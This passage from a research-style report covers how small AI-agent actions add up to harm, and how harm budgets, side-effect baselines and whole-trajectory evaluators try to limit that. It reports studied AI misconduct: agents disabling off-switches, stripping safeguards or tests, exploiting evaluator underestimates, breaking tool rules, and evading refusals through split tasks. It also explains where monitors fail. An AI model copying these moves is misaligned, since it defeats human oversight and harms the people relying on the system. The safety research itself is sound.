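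An appendix to the paper proves that, with enough computing power, the trained predictor approaches the ideal one, so the guarded system inherits the ideal system's safety. But the proof assumes that the ideal system's actions are safe in total. The paper's main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor whose errors line up in a way that hides harm.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest a way to limit the total. If designers can establish how the increases from single releases combine over a deployment of limited length, they can divide *A*<sub>safe</sub> among the releases, either in fixed shares or as a budget that each release draws on. They leave the details to future work, including when such a budget should reset.

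### How differential privacy adds up small losses

Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for releasing statistics about people, has a proven rule for combining small increases. Suppose the shop lets researchers query its customer database and adds random noise to every answer. An answer has a privacy loss of at most *ε* if adding or removing one customer's record changes the probability of any possible answer by a factor of at most *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>. Seeing the answer then changes a researcher's log-odds that a particular customer is in the database by at most *ε*.

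Under *basic composition*, these losses add. After 100 queries with a loss of 0.1 each, the total is at most 10. A researcher who initially thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that a customer was in the database could raise that estimate to at most about 2.2 per cent. This matches the figure in the example of the 100 answers, but here additivity is a theorem. It holds even if the researcher chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, much as an agent chooses each action after seeing the earlier results.

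*Advanced composition* gives a tighter limit in exchange for a small chance *δ* that the loss exceeds it. For *n* queries, the total is at most

*ε*√(2*n* ln(1/*δ*)) + *nε*(*e*<sup>*ε*</sup> − 1).

With 100 queries at 0.1 each and *δ* set to one in a million, the first term is about 5.26 and the second about 1.05, for a total of 6.3 instead of 10. The odds can grow by a factor of about 550 instead of 22,000. The limit is lower because noisy answers partly cancel. Some happen to make it look more likely that the customer is in the database and others less likely, so the average loss is much smaller than the maximum.

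A harm evaluator can't simply use the lower figure. One server restart, for example, does not restore the shopping baskets that customers lost in another. The designers have to add up the full amounts unless they can show that harms cancel in a similar way or that the average harm is far below the limit.

### Harm budgets

The keeper of a private database can stop answering queries once the total loss reaches a chosen level. A *harm budget* does the same for an agent's actions. It is a fixed total of expected harm or risk that a whole trajectory may use up. For the company with the web shop, it would work like this:

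1. Before the month begins, the company sets the budget at 50 units, the most harm that it accepts in total.
2. When the agent proposes a command, the evaluator estimates how much harm the command would add.
3. If the estimate is within both the limit of 5 units per action and the amount left in the budget, the command runs and the evaluator subtracts the estimate.
4. Otherwise the evaluator vetoes the command.

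This budget runs out after 25 restarts at 2 units each. If the agent first switches off twelve of the shop's automatic tests, at 4 units each, it has enough left for one restart.

The mathematics comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A *Markov decision process* describes a task by its possible states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward for each step. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward on average. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost for each step and a limit *B* on the total:

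maximise the expected value of *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ,
while the expected value of *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ stays at or below *B*.

*Saute RL* (2022), which traces this framework to work by Altman in 1999, aims to keep the total within the limit in practically every run. This is stricter than a limit on expected cost, which applies only to the average. An agent could average 50 units of harm a month by causing none in nine months out of ten and 500 units in the tenth.

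It does so by making the remaining budget part of the state. The remainder *z* starts at *B* and falls with every cost:

*z*ₜ₊₁ = *z*ₜ − *c*ₜ.

The method also changes the objective so that exceeding the budget counts as infinitely bad. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the best action depends only on the current state, so the best response to the same server fault is the same restart on the 2nd and on the 28th. Adding *z* to the state makes the two situations different. An agent trained this way can learn to save its budget for important work, whereas an evaluator that only checks the remaining budget would let early, trivial commands use it up. By varying the starting budget during training, *Saute RL* can also produce one policy that works for many budgets.

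*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes several later variants of this idea. In one, by McMahan and Zhu, the limit has to hold at every step. They give planning algorithms and also prove that some of these problems are computationally hard.

Designers have begun to apply budgets to language-model agents. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) borrows from insurance by pricing each action that can't be undone and letting it run only if a conservative version of the price fits within the remaining reserve. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) deducts each step's tail risk, the danger from unusually bad outcomes, from a budget. If a step would use exactly what is left, the system allows it and then ends the task. If a step would use more, the system rejects it, returns to the safety state it had before the step, and chooses among the other actions.

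*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) compares a budget with limits on single actions in a simulation of fifty purchasing agents that work for one company. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company tolerates $250,000 of unrecoverable spending in a trading day. All the agents watch the same prices, so a sudden rise makes them all want to buy at once. The orders come from fifty agents instead of one, but a limit on each order still does not limit the total.

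The system approved every purchase when it limited only single orders and each agent's rate of ordering. Unrecoverable spending exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the tolerance. The limits were sufficient with ten agents, but with 1,000 agents spending reached 48 times the tolerance, even though every agent still followed its own rules. The budget version kept one running total for the company and refused any order that would take the total over $250,000, and it stayed within the tolerance in every run.

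Mohammadi also tested a circuit breaker, which stops all purchases once measured losses reach the tolerance. With instant measurement, losses exceeded the tolerance by only 3 per cent, but with a delay of 50 time steps they reached 2.2 times the tolerance, because the agents had already committed the money. The system therefore has to subtract an action's cost from the budget before the action runs. In Mohammadi's design, an agent reserves part of the budget when it proposes an action, and the system returns that part if the action does not go ahead. Without the reservation, two agents could check the same balance at the same moment and both spend it.

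### Where budgets fail

A budget guarantees only that the recorded charges stay within the total limit. Whether the actual harm also stays within it depends on how much each action is charged, and Mohammadi's main results assume that these charges are correct.

An evaluator can assess every action correctly by itself and still underestimate the harm the actions cause together. It would subtract 1 unit for copying the customer database to a test server and 1 unit for opening that server to the internet, although the two commands together cause 400 units of harm. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical model for monitoring AI risk, includes a term for this discrepancy, the "interaction error". If separate parts of a system have their own risk budgets, the total risk stays below the sum of the budgets plus this error. In the server example, the error is 398 units, almost eight times the company's monthly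 budget. In a complex system, designers may have to estimate the error instead of assuming that it is small.

An evaluator could avoid this error by attributing to the second command all the harm it adds, 399 units, but only if the evaluator knows about the first command and understands how the two interact.

A shared cause can have a similar effect. In one of Mohammadi's tests, the event that made all the agents buy at once also reduced the share of their spending that the company could recover, from 75 to 25 per cent. The budget still used prices from normal conditions, so the account appeared to be in order even though actual losses exceeded the tolerance in 59 per cent of runs. Raising the prices during the event helped only if the system detected the event almost immediately. With a delay of five time steps in a fifty-step event, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39 per cent of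 runs.

Small errors in the evaluator's estimates also add up. Suppose it estimates that deleting an old log file does 0.05 units of harm when the true figure is 0.15. An error of 0.1 units hardly matters once, but after 1,000 deletions the evaluator has recorded 50 units of harm and the agent has done 150. The errors would mostly cancel over so many actions if the estimates were too high as often as too low, but when the errors are in the same direction, their total grows in proportion to the number of actions.

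When the evaluator vetoes a command, the agent proposes others until one passes. Commands whose harm the evaluator underestimates pass more easily than equally harmful commands whose harm it estimates correctly, so underestimates are likely to be more common among the commands that run than among those the agent proposes. This happens even if the agent isn't trying to get around the evaluator. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio also raises the possibility that an agent learns to exploit such errors, and lists correcting for them as an unsolved problem.

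The slot-machine experiment shows how an evaluator can be cautious on average and still make this kind of mistake. Bengio and colleagues checked how often the second cautious guardrail's estimate exceeded the true risk. When the fraction was high, this happened considerably more often than the theory guaranteed. But most of the overestimates were for safer levers, and for levers with a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the estimate was usually too low.

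Designers can protect against underestimates by raising every price. Mohammadi recommends this because overpricing is easier to notice than underpricing. When the simulated prices were half the correct level, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32 per cent of runs and nothing in the account revealed it. When prices were four times the correct level, the agents could carry out only 5 per cent, by value, of the purchases they proposed, which any manager would notice.

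However, an evaluator that stops 95 per cent of the work is of little use. Even with correct prices, the simulated company's budget ran out during the rush to buy, and ordinary purchases had to wait for the next budget period. Doubling the budget let more of them through, but losses then exceeded the tolerance in up to a third of runs. Letting a human authority approve a limited number of extra purchases worked better. It restored activity after the rush to 93 per cent of normal and added $75,000 of exposure, which the company had knowingly accepted.

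Stopping can also be dangerous. Suppose the server agent has used up its 50 units by the 20th, and on the 21st a supplier announces a serious security flaw and releases a patch. Installing the patch carries a small risk, so the evaluator vetoes it, and the servers stay open to attack for the rest of the month. Bengio and colleagues restrict their analysis to situations in which withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and note that an agent needs a safe default action instead. The company's evaluator could count only the harm the patch adds compared with leaving the flaw in place, which might be zero.

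## Gradual erosion and the choice of baseline

To measure the harm an action does, an evaluator compares the result with a *baseline* state of the world. For a security patch, the baseline could be the servers with the flaw left in place, or the servers as they were on the 1st of the month. The second comparison also counts everything else that has changed since the 1st, including the effects of the agent's earlier commands, so the evaluator might reach the opposite verdict. The choice matters most when damage builds up slowly, because a baseline that is updated as the damage accumulates hides it.

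### Three baselines

Researchers developed the main options while studying side effects, the damage an agent does on the way to its goal:

- The **starting state** is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The **inaction baseline** is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- The **stepwise inaction baseline** is the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

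Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared all three in small grid worlds. At each step, their agent receives

reward − *β* × *d*(current state, baseline),

where *d* measures how far the current state is from the baseline and *β* sets how heavily that distance counts.

In one environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it. The agent's task has nothing to do with the sushi. Eating the dish permanently changes the environment from its starting state, so agents penalized for such changes took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. The inaction baseline removes this incentive because the customer would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing.

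The inaction baseline creates a different problem. In another experiment, a vase moves along a belt and will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. In most versions of the experiment, the agent took the vase off, collected its points and put the vase back on the belt.

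*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. Once the vase is off the belt, skipping the next action would leave it off, so the new baseline contains an intact vase. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. In five tests, the paper's full method had no bad side effects. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person, and with the inaction baseline it put the vase back.

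The stepwise baseline has trouble with delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Turner and colleagues describe an off-switch that shuts the agent down unless the agent disables it within two steps. In a one-step comparison, disabling the switch immediately seems to change little, because the agent could still disable it on the next step, so the penalty is 1. A comparison with an actual shutdown gives a penalty of 250 at the discount rate in their experiments.

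The remedy is to project what happens with and without the action, assuming the agent does nothing more in either case. This would catch the agent that switched off the job renewing the shop's security certificates, since the certificates expire only if the job is switched off.

### Measuring the distance

The measure *d* also affects the result. A simple measure depends only on whether the agent could still get back to the baseline, and gives the maximum penalty of 1 if it could not. Breaking one vase then gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred, so with a fixed baseline, an agent that has broken one vase can break the other ninety-nine without further penalty.

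Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be a score from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*, with 0 meaning that it can't. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all possible states *s*:

*d* = average over *s* of max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current state; *s*), 0).

Suppose the shop's servers have 1,000 possible configurations, and the company could restore any of them from the baseline. The penalty is 0.01 if deleting one old backup makes 10 of them impossible to restore, and 0.9 if deleting every backup makes 900 impossible to restore.

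Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. The designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions, each of which scores the world in its own way, and let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward of type *i* that the agent could still earn after taking action *a* in state *s*. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty for an action is

|*Q*₁(*s*, *a*) − *Q*₁(*s*, ∅)| + |*Q*₂(*s*, *a*) − *Q*₂(*s*, ∅)| + …

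The penalty applies to gains as well as losses in what the agent can achieve. If it applied only to losses, an agent about to be shut down could disable its off-switch without penalty, since staying switched on only increases what it can achieve. In the tests, the versions that penalised only losses did disable the switch.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designers care about. Five randomly generated reward functions were enough to make the agent avoid side effects, probably because an action that badly damages the surroundings interferes with most goals. That is encouraging for designers who can't list every possible harm, although the experiments used only tiny grid worlds. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impossible in an environment as large as a company's servers.

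*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the idea to other kinds of scores and adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent runs to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. Even with this limit, the total number of bad outcomes can grow with the number of actions.

### A slow drain on a reserve

The stepwise baseline suits an agent that learns from penalties, because the penalties add up over the whole run. An agent that breaks a hundred vases is penalized a hundred times. But if an evaluator only compares each action with a limit and keeps no running total, the stepwise baseline leaves out the harm done by earlier actions.

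Suppose the shop keeps 1,000 gigabytes of disk space free for emergencies, and the evaluator allows any command that uses no more than 2 per cent of the space free at that moment. The agent's first command uses 20 gigabytes, its second 19.6, and so on. After *n* commands,

1,000 × 0.98ⁿ

gigabytes remain. That is 503 after 34 commands and 493 after 35, so half the reserve has gone. After 100 commands, only 133 gigabytes remain. No command ever exceeds the limit, and each uses less space than the one before.

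Suppose the evaluator also refuses any command that would take the reserve more than 20 per cent below its level at the start of the month. Eleven commands leave 801 gigabytes. The twelfth would leave 785, so the evaluator refuses it.

A harm budget would stop the drain at about the same point, but in this case the fixed baseline lets the evaluator measure the free space directly, so small errors in its estimates don't accumulate. If the agent deletes its own temporary files, the measurement also includes the recovered space, with no need for a separate rule to restore part of a budget.

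A fixed starting state has a disadvantage: it counts changes the agent did not cause against the agent. Suppose customers upload 180 gigabytes of photographs during the first week. The reserve has fallen to 820 gigabytes before the agent has used any of it. The agent's first command leaves 804, and the evaluator vetoes the second. If customers had uploaded 20 gigabytes more, the agent could not have used any space. If the agent learns that free space determines what it may do, it has a reason to delete the customers' photographs, as in the sushi problem.

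The inaction baseline avoids blaming the agent for the photographs, because customers would have uploaded them anyway. But somebody has to estimate what the servers would look like if the agent had never run, and this gets harder every day. Krakovna and colleagues could use a perfect simulation of their grid worlds to work this out. The estimate may also be a poor standard. If the disks would have filled up on the 6th without the agent and taken the shop offline, almost anything the agent does afterwards looks good by comparison.

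Krakovna and colleagues note a similar weakness in the stepwise baseline. An agent driving a car along a winding road would crash if it did nothing at any moment, so it is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but such a default is hard to define for tasks in general.

The company could keep the starting state and update it for changes with a known outside cause, such as the photographs. Updating it on a schedule would be risky. If the evaluator recorded a new starting state every morning, the agent could use nearly 20 per cent of the remaining reserve each day, leaving about 41 per cent after four days.

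### Removing safeguards one at a time

Measuring against a fixed baseline reveals the slow drain because the total loss is visible. The erosion of safeguards is harder to detect because the early steps barely change the probability of harm.

Suppose three safeguards protect the shop's order database from faulty updates: an automatic test, a trial run on a copy, and a monitor that reverses damaging changes. Each fails to stop 1 per cent of faulty updates, and the failures are independent. A faulty update gets past all three with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. All three slow the agent down, so it removes them one by one.

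| Safeguards left | Chance that a faulty update gets through | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0001% | | |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.0099 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 100% | 99 | unlimited |

If losing the database would cost 500 units, the company's limit of 5 units per action allows each action to raise the chance of losing it by up to one percentage point. The evaluator approves the first two removals and vetoes the third. After the first two, a faulty update is 10,000 times as likely to get through as at the start. If there are 100 faulty updates over the following year, the chance that at least one destroys the database is 63 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent before the removals.

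Changing the baseline would not help here, because even measured from the starting state, the first two removals together add 0.9999 percentage points, which is under the limit. The log-odds scale helps because it measures the factor by which the odds grow. With a limit of 0.1 on each action, the evaluator flags the first removal, whose log-odds increase is 46 times the limit.

The log-odds scale has the opposite weakness when the risk is already high. Suppose the shop has a 20 per cent chance of a brief outage during its sale, and each maintenance job that the agent postpones adds 1.2 percentage points. The first postponement raises the log-odds by only 0.07, and later ones by less. All twenty-five postponements would therefore pass a log-odds limit of 0.1, although together they raise the chance of an outage to 50 per cent. The limit of one percentage point would have stopped the first.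 An evaluator that needs to catch both patterns could apply both limits and measure each from a fixed baseline, since a series of 0.9-point postponements would pass both limits if each postponement were judged separately.

### Code that gets worse with every edit

The best evidence so far that this kind of damage builds up without an attacker comes from programming agents. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten pieces of secure code and asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to improve each one ten times in a row under four kinds of instruction. No human reviewed the code between rounds. After five rounds, critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6 per cent. Counting all severities, the average number of vulnerabilities per sample rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in the last three.

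One case closely resembles the removal of safeguards. Asked to make a memory-handling function faster, the model removed the checks that keep the program within its assigned memory in the first round. Later rounds added shortcuts that would have been less dangerous with the checks in place. Even requests for better security led to 38 vulnerabilities, compared with 158 for requests for new features.

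Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, tested fifteen newer models on 36 programming problems. Each problem comes in three to eight stages, and at every stage the agent has to extend the code it wrote earlier to meet new requirements. The researchers measured *structural erosion*, the tendency to pile new logic into functions that are already complicated. They give each function a mass,

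complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity counts the separate paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines has a mass of 120. If the rest of the program consists of four functions with a mass of 15 each, erosion is 120 ÷ 180, or 0.67.

Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the agents' runs. In one run, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, as the agent added near-identical branches for each new option. The average cost per stage more than doubled from first to last, while the share of stages that passed the core-function tests fell from 64.6 to 35.5 per cent.

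Human programmers' code also erodes, but less. Orlanski and colleagues examined the histories of 473 public Python projects and found that erosion rose in 53 per cent of them. The agents' code eroded about five times as fast per step. Part of the gap may come from step size, because a stage in the benchmark adds a whole feature, while a step in a project's history can be a one-line correction.

Telling GPT 5.5 which bad habits to avoid lowered its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the model also passed fewer stages completely. Across models, better instructions raised the starting quality, but quality mostly kept declining at a similar rate.

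Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) found in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* that a common way of checking every edit can make gradual erosion worse. In 43.7 per cent of their runs with GPT-4o, the code had more vulnerabilities after ten rounds of edits than at the start. They then added a static analyser, a program that searches code for known patterns of vulnerability, and rejected any edit that introduced a new vulnerability it could detect. The share of runs with hidden degradation, such as the deletion of an input check, which matches no known pattern, rose from 12.5 to 20.8 per cent.

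The analyser compared each version with the one just before it, which is a moving baseline. In principle, that is safe when the tolerance is zero. If *V*ᵢ is the number of vulnerabilities after round *i*, and no round may increase it, then

*V*ₙ ≤ *V*ₙ₋₁ ≤ … ≤ *V*₀,

so the final version can't be worse than the first. But the guarantee covers only what the analyser counts, and it does not count missing safeguards.

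Chen and colleagues' own system lists the code's safeguards, rejects edits that remove or weaken the important ones, and limits the size of each edit. With this system, hidden degradation fell to 2.1 per cent. The most important entries on the list never expire, so they act as a fixed baseline for the safeguards. An agent that needs to rewrite a protected check has to submit a request, and the system verifies that the new code covers everything the old check did.

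### When the standard moves

All these checks apply the same standard from the first round to the last, but human evaluators may not. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), a study of industrial accidents, describes workers who have some freedom in how they do their jobs and keep trying small variations. Management rewards the cheaper ones, and workers prefer those that take less effort. Over time, ordinary practice moves towards the boundary of what is safe.

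Layers of protection can hide a gradual loss of safety. When someone bypasses one of several safeguards, nothing visible happens, because the others still work. Rasmussen concludes that such safeguards are likely to degrade systematically under pressure to cut costs. He traces the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to decisions in separate departments about equipment, passenger numbers, docking and schedules. Each department was trying to save money or time, and none could see how much the others had already reduced the safety margin.

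*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation under various conditions. The simulation builds in the pressures Rasmussen described, so the result shows that his explanation is coherent, but not how often real organisations behave this way.

In Rasmussen's account, people can cross the boundary without noticing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case in which people noticed the warning signs but came to accept them. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, hot gas had repeatedly damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed its booster rockets. Engineers investigated the damage and made repairs, and the shuttles kept returning safely. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits Vaughan's 1996 book with popularising her term *normalization of deviance*, in which departures from a safety standard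 become part of normal practice.

Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why the damage did not alarm the engineers. A flight with damage might be followed by one with less, which suggested that the repair had worked. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to happen again. Others happened so often that they seemed to show the shuttle was working as predicted. Each assessment that the damage was acceptable then became part of the evidence for the next, and NASA's formal pre-launch reviews confirmed the pattern instead of reversing it. The same happened with foam that struck the shuttles during launch, until a strike led to the destruction of Columbia in 2003.

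NASA stopped flights for problems that were clearly dangerous on their own, such as a cracked fuel duct. Its reviews worked like an evaluator with a stepwise baseline, which can catch a sudden change but not a slow one. A reviewer who compared the latest damage with the original design would have had to decide whether any seal erosion was acceptable, because the seals were not supposed to erode at all.

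Rasmussen doubts that larger safety margins or awareness campaigns solve the problem. People adapt to a larger margin by using it up, and a campaign works only while it continues to counter the pressure to save money. He recommends making the boundary explicit and visible to the people working near it. For the server agent, the company could show the administrator, next to each command that needs approval, how much reserve is left and how many safeguards are still running.

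### Approval by habit

People who approve an agent's commands can also stop comparing them with any standard. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they examine plans more closely than single commands.

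Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on programming tasks without knowing which part of their behaviour the experiment measured. One prompt in each session asked for permission to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the prompt came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more prompts. The company's automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, however long the session had lasted. Anthropic published these figures in support of its own product, and testers may take less care in a borrowed environment than people do with their own code. That difference is less likely to explain the decline within a session, since early and late prompts appeared in the same environment.

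Users also make lasting changes to what the agent may do. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules cover the programs that run Python or JavaScript code, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. Each rule saves the user a few interruptions but stays in force after the task that prompted it. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest rules so that the classifier checks those commands again, then restores the rules when the user leaves that mode.

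Growing trust may explain part of this. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 57.0 per cent said they were more likely to grant a permission when experience or reputation led them to trust the tool or its maker. That can be reasonable, since a good record is evidence about the agent, but it is weak evidence about slow damage. An agent can remove safeguards one at a time without causing an incident while any of them remain.

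Many of the practitioners also described limits they would keep however much they trusted an agent. For example, 56.1 per cent said they would never give an agent full administrative access to a computer, and 23.4 per cent said they would never let it delete anything. Such rules are crude, but they don't depend on what the user has approved before.

Withdrawing old permissions would help too. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few of them let users edit or revoke earlier permissions, although most of the five commercial agents it examined did. Even with that option, users need a reason to review what they have allowed. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people become significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent makes a mistake. An agent that uses up a reserve 2 per cent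 at a time may never make a mistake that anyone notices, so the user may have no reason to reconsider.

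## Steps harmful only together, and evaluators that read the whole record

An agent that drains a reserve or removes safeguards changes something an evaluator could measure, such as free disk space or the number of tests still running. Other sequences look harmless by every such measure until the last step. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai et al., 2025) gives the example of a financial assistant that makes a series of fund transfers. Each transfer is valid on its own, but together they lock money that the user needs into investments that are hard to sell.

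### When every step scores zero

Suppose a user has $60,000 in savings and must pay a $40,000 deposit on a house in June. The user asks an agent to earn more interest, and each week the agent moves $5,000 into a fund that returns money only after a year's notice. The evaluator estimates how much each transfer is likely to lose. The fund is safe and the money still belongs to the user, so the estimate is zero every time. The first four transfers leave $40,000 available, but the fifth leaves $35,000, and the user can no longer pay the deposit.

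In the earlier notation, *h*(*a*ᵢ) is zero for every transfer, while *H* is the harm of losing the house. No limit on single actions catches this, since even a limit of zero allows an action whose estimated harm is zero. A harm budget fails too, because the estimates add up to zero, even if each is multiplied by ten. The evaluator could assign a fixed amount of harm to every transfer, but the budget would then only limit the number of transfers and would run out just as fast on harmless moves between two ordinary accounts.

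A rule that requires $40,000 to stay available would stop the fifth transfer. But someone has to think of that rule beforehand, and nobody can do so for every dangerous combination. A month with 3,000 commands contains about 4.5 million pairs, and some dangerous combinations involve more than two commands.

An evaluator that reads the whole record may not need such a list. If the record contains the user's message about the house and the four earlier transfers, the evaluator can estimate the true harm of the fifth and veto it under the ordinary limit. A per-action evaluator only needs more input in this case. More input would not be enough for the forty server restarts, because each one did only 2 units of harm. Limiting their combined harm requires *trajectory-level evaluation*, which judges a sequence of actions, past or predicted, as a whole against a single limit.

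### How often agents do harm over several steps

In *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 356 tasks in a closed environment with real tools, including a web browser, a command line and a messaging program. In some tasks the user wants something harmful. In others the user means well, but a simulated colleague does not, or the easiest way to finish the job is unsafe. GPT-4.1 read each trajectory and judged whether the agent had behaved safely. In tasks where the agent got far enough to encounter the danger, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely 49 per cent of the time and o3-mini 73 per cent.

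When nobody in the task had bad intentions, the rates of unsafe behaviour still ranged from 50 to 86 per cent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest of these rates but behaved unsafely in only 30 per cent of the tasks with malicious users, which suggests that it had learned to refuse bad requests more than to notice dangers in ordinary ones. In one task, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key directly into a program's code to get the program working. Vijayvargiya and colleagues observed individually safe steps adding up to unsafe outcomes, but their overall rates also include single bad actions like this one.

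*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) focuses on combined harm, with 2,653 cases that each pair a harmful objective with steps that look legitimate individually. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the trajectories and decided whether the agent had done the harm. The results depended heavily on the program that ran the agent. With the model Kimi-K2, the agent did the harm in 25 per cent of cases in Claude Code, 71 per cent in OpenClaw and 90 per cent in IFlow.

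For another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the judge also assessed the trajectory at several earlier points. The share of cases it judged harmful rose from 23 per cent after the first step to 64 per cent at the end in IFlow, and from 30 to 64 per cent in OpenClaw. In Claude Code, the share rose only from 33.5 to 43 per cent, so the judge had already found most of the harm after one step. Feng and colleagues conclude that evaluating single steps would miss most of the harm, which is true of IFlow and OpenClaw but not of Claude Code.

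Splitting a harmful task can also make a model less likely to refuse it. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a study with 50 agent tasks, reports that GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 50 to 10 per cent when the model received harmful tasks as a series of seemingly harmless parts.

In both of these studies someone intends the harm, unlike in the web shop example. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used only innocent requests. Its 210 tasks cover fields such as finance, healthcare and software engineering, and each has rules about which tools and files the agents may use and what they may tell one another. Logs hidden from the agents recorded every tool call, file access and message. Agents could finish a task correctly but break the rules along the way, which a check of the final answer would have missed. On a scale where 1 means no violations,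 average compliance ranged from 0.34 to 0.77 across ten combinations of model and program. Among the models tested in OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most work and had the lowest compliance.

Violations increased with the number of actions, but this does not prove that later actions are more dangerous than early ones, because the total would also rise if every action had the same small chance of breaking a rule. Many of the violations, such as opening a forbidden file, break a rule on their own, so a per-action evaluator that knew the rules could have vetoed them. The study is therefore stronger evidence against checking only the final answer than against checking one action at a time.

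### How well evaluators judge a whole record

Feng and colleagues also made the most direct comparison between one step and the full sequence. They tested four *guard models*, which are trained to flag unsafe text, by giving each one the first step of a case, then the first two steps, and so on.

| Guard model | Flagged from the first step | From the first three steps | From all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
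| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 4.1% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 2.3% | 11.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 1.4% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.9% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

Every guard did better when it read all the steps, but the best one still missed 73 per cent of the cases. The guards read descriptions of the steps, not the actions an agent took. Every case was harmful, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the guards recognised the dangerous combination or flag longer texts more often.

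A test can separate the two only if it also includes harmless records. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 503 safe and 497 unsafe trajectories, which a model generated and five reviewers checked. In some, an early step that looks harmless becomes dangerous several turns later. The last column below is calculated from the accuracy that Li and colleagues report.

| Evaluator | Unsafe trajectories caught | Safe trajectories wrongly flagged |
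|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | about 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | about 23% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 89% | about 61% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6% | about 2% |

The guard model Qwen3-Guard, whose standard instructions are to assess only the last reply, caught 0.4 per cent of the unsafe trajectories. Qwen3-4B, a general model from the same family, caught only 6 per cent even though it was instructed to judge the whole trajectory. AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B, which its developers trained on trajectories, caught 89 per cent. A small model seems to need training before it can make much use of the full record, though even with training AgentDoG also flagged most of the safe trajectories.

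Luo and colleagues improve an evaluator without retraining it. Their system, AgentAuditor, sorts past records by setting, type of risk and the agent's behaviour, then selects representative cases and has the model explain why each is safe or unsafe. For each new record, it finds the three most similar cases and gives them to the model with their explanations. On the researchers' own set of safety records, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from 68 to 91 per cent. On R-Judge, an older benchmark, accuracy reached 96.1 per cent, compared with 95.7 per cent for an average human annotator.

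These records are short, averaging about five turns, and the stored cases came from the same collections as the test records. An evaluator of server work might have few similar cases to draw on. The stored cases matter, because when Luo and colleagues asked the model to reason step by step without them, its accuracy on R-Judge fell from 81 to 78 per cent, and it gave too much weight to unlikely risks.

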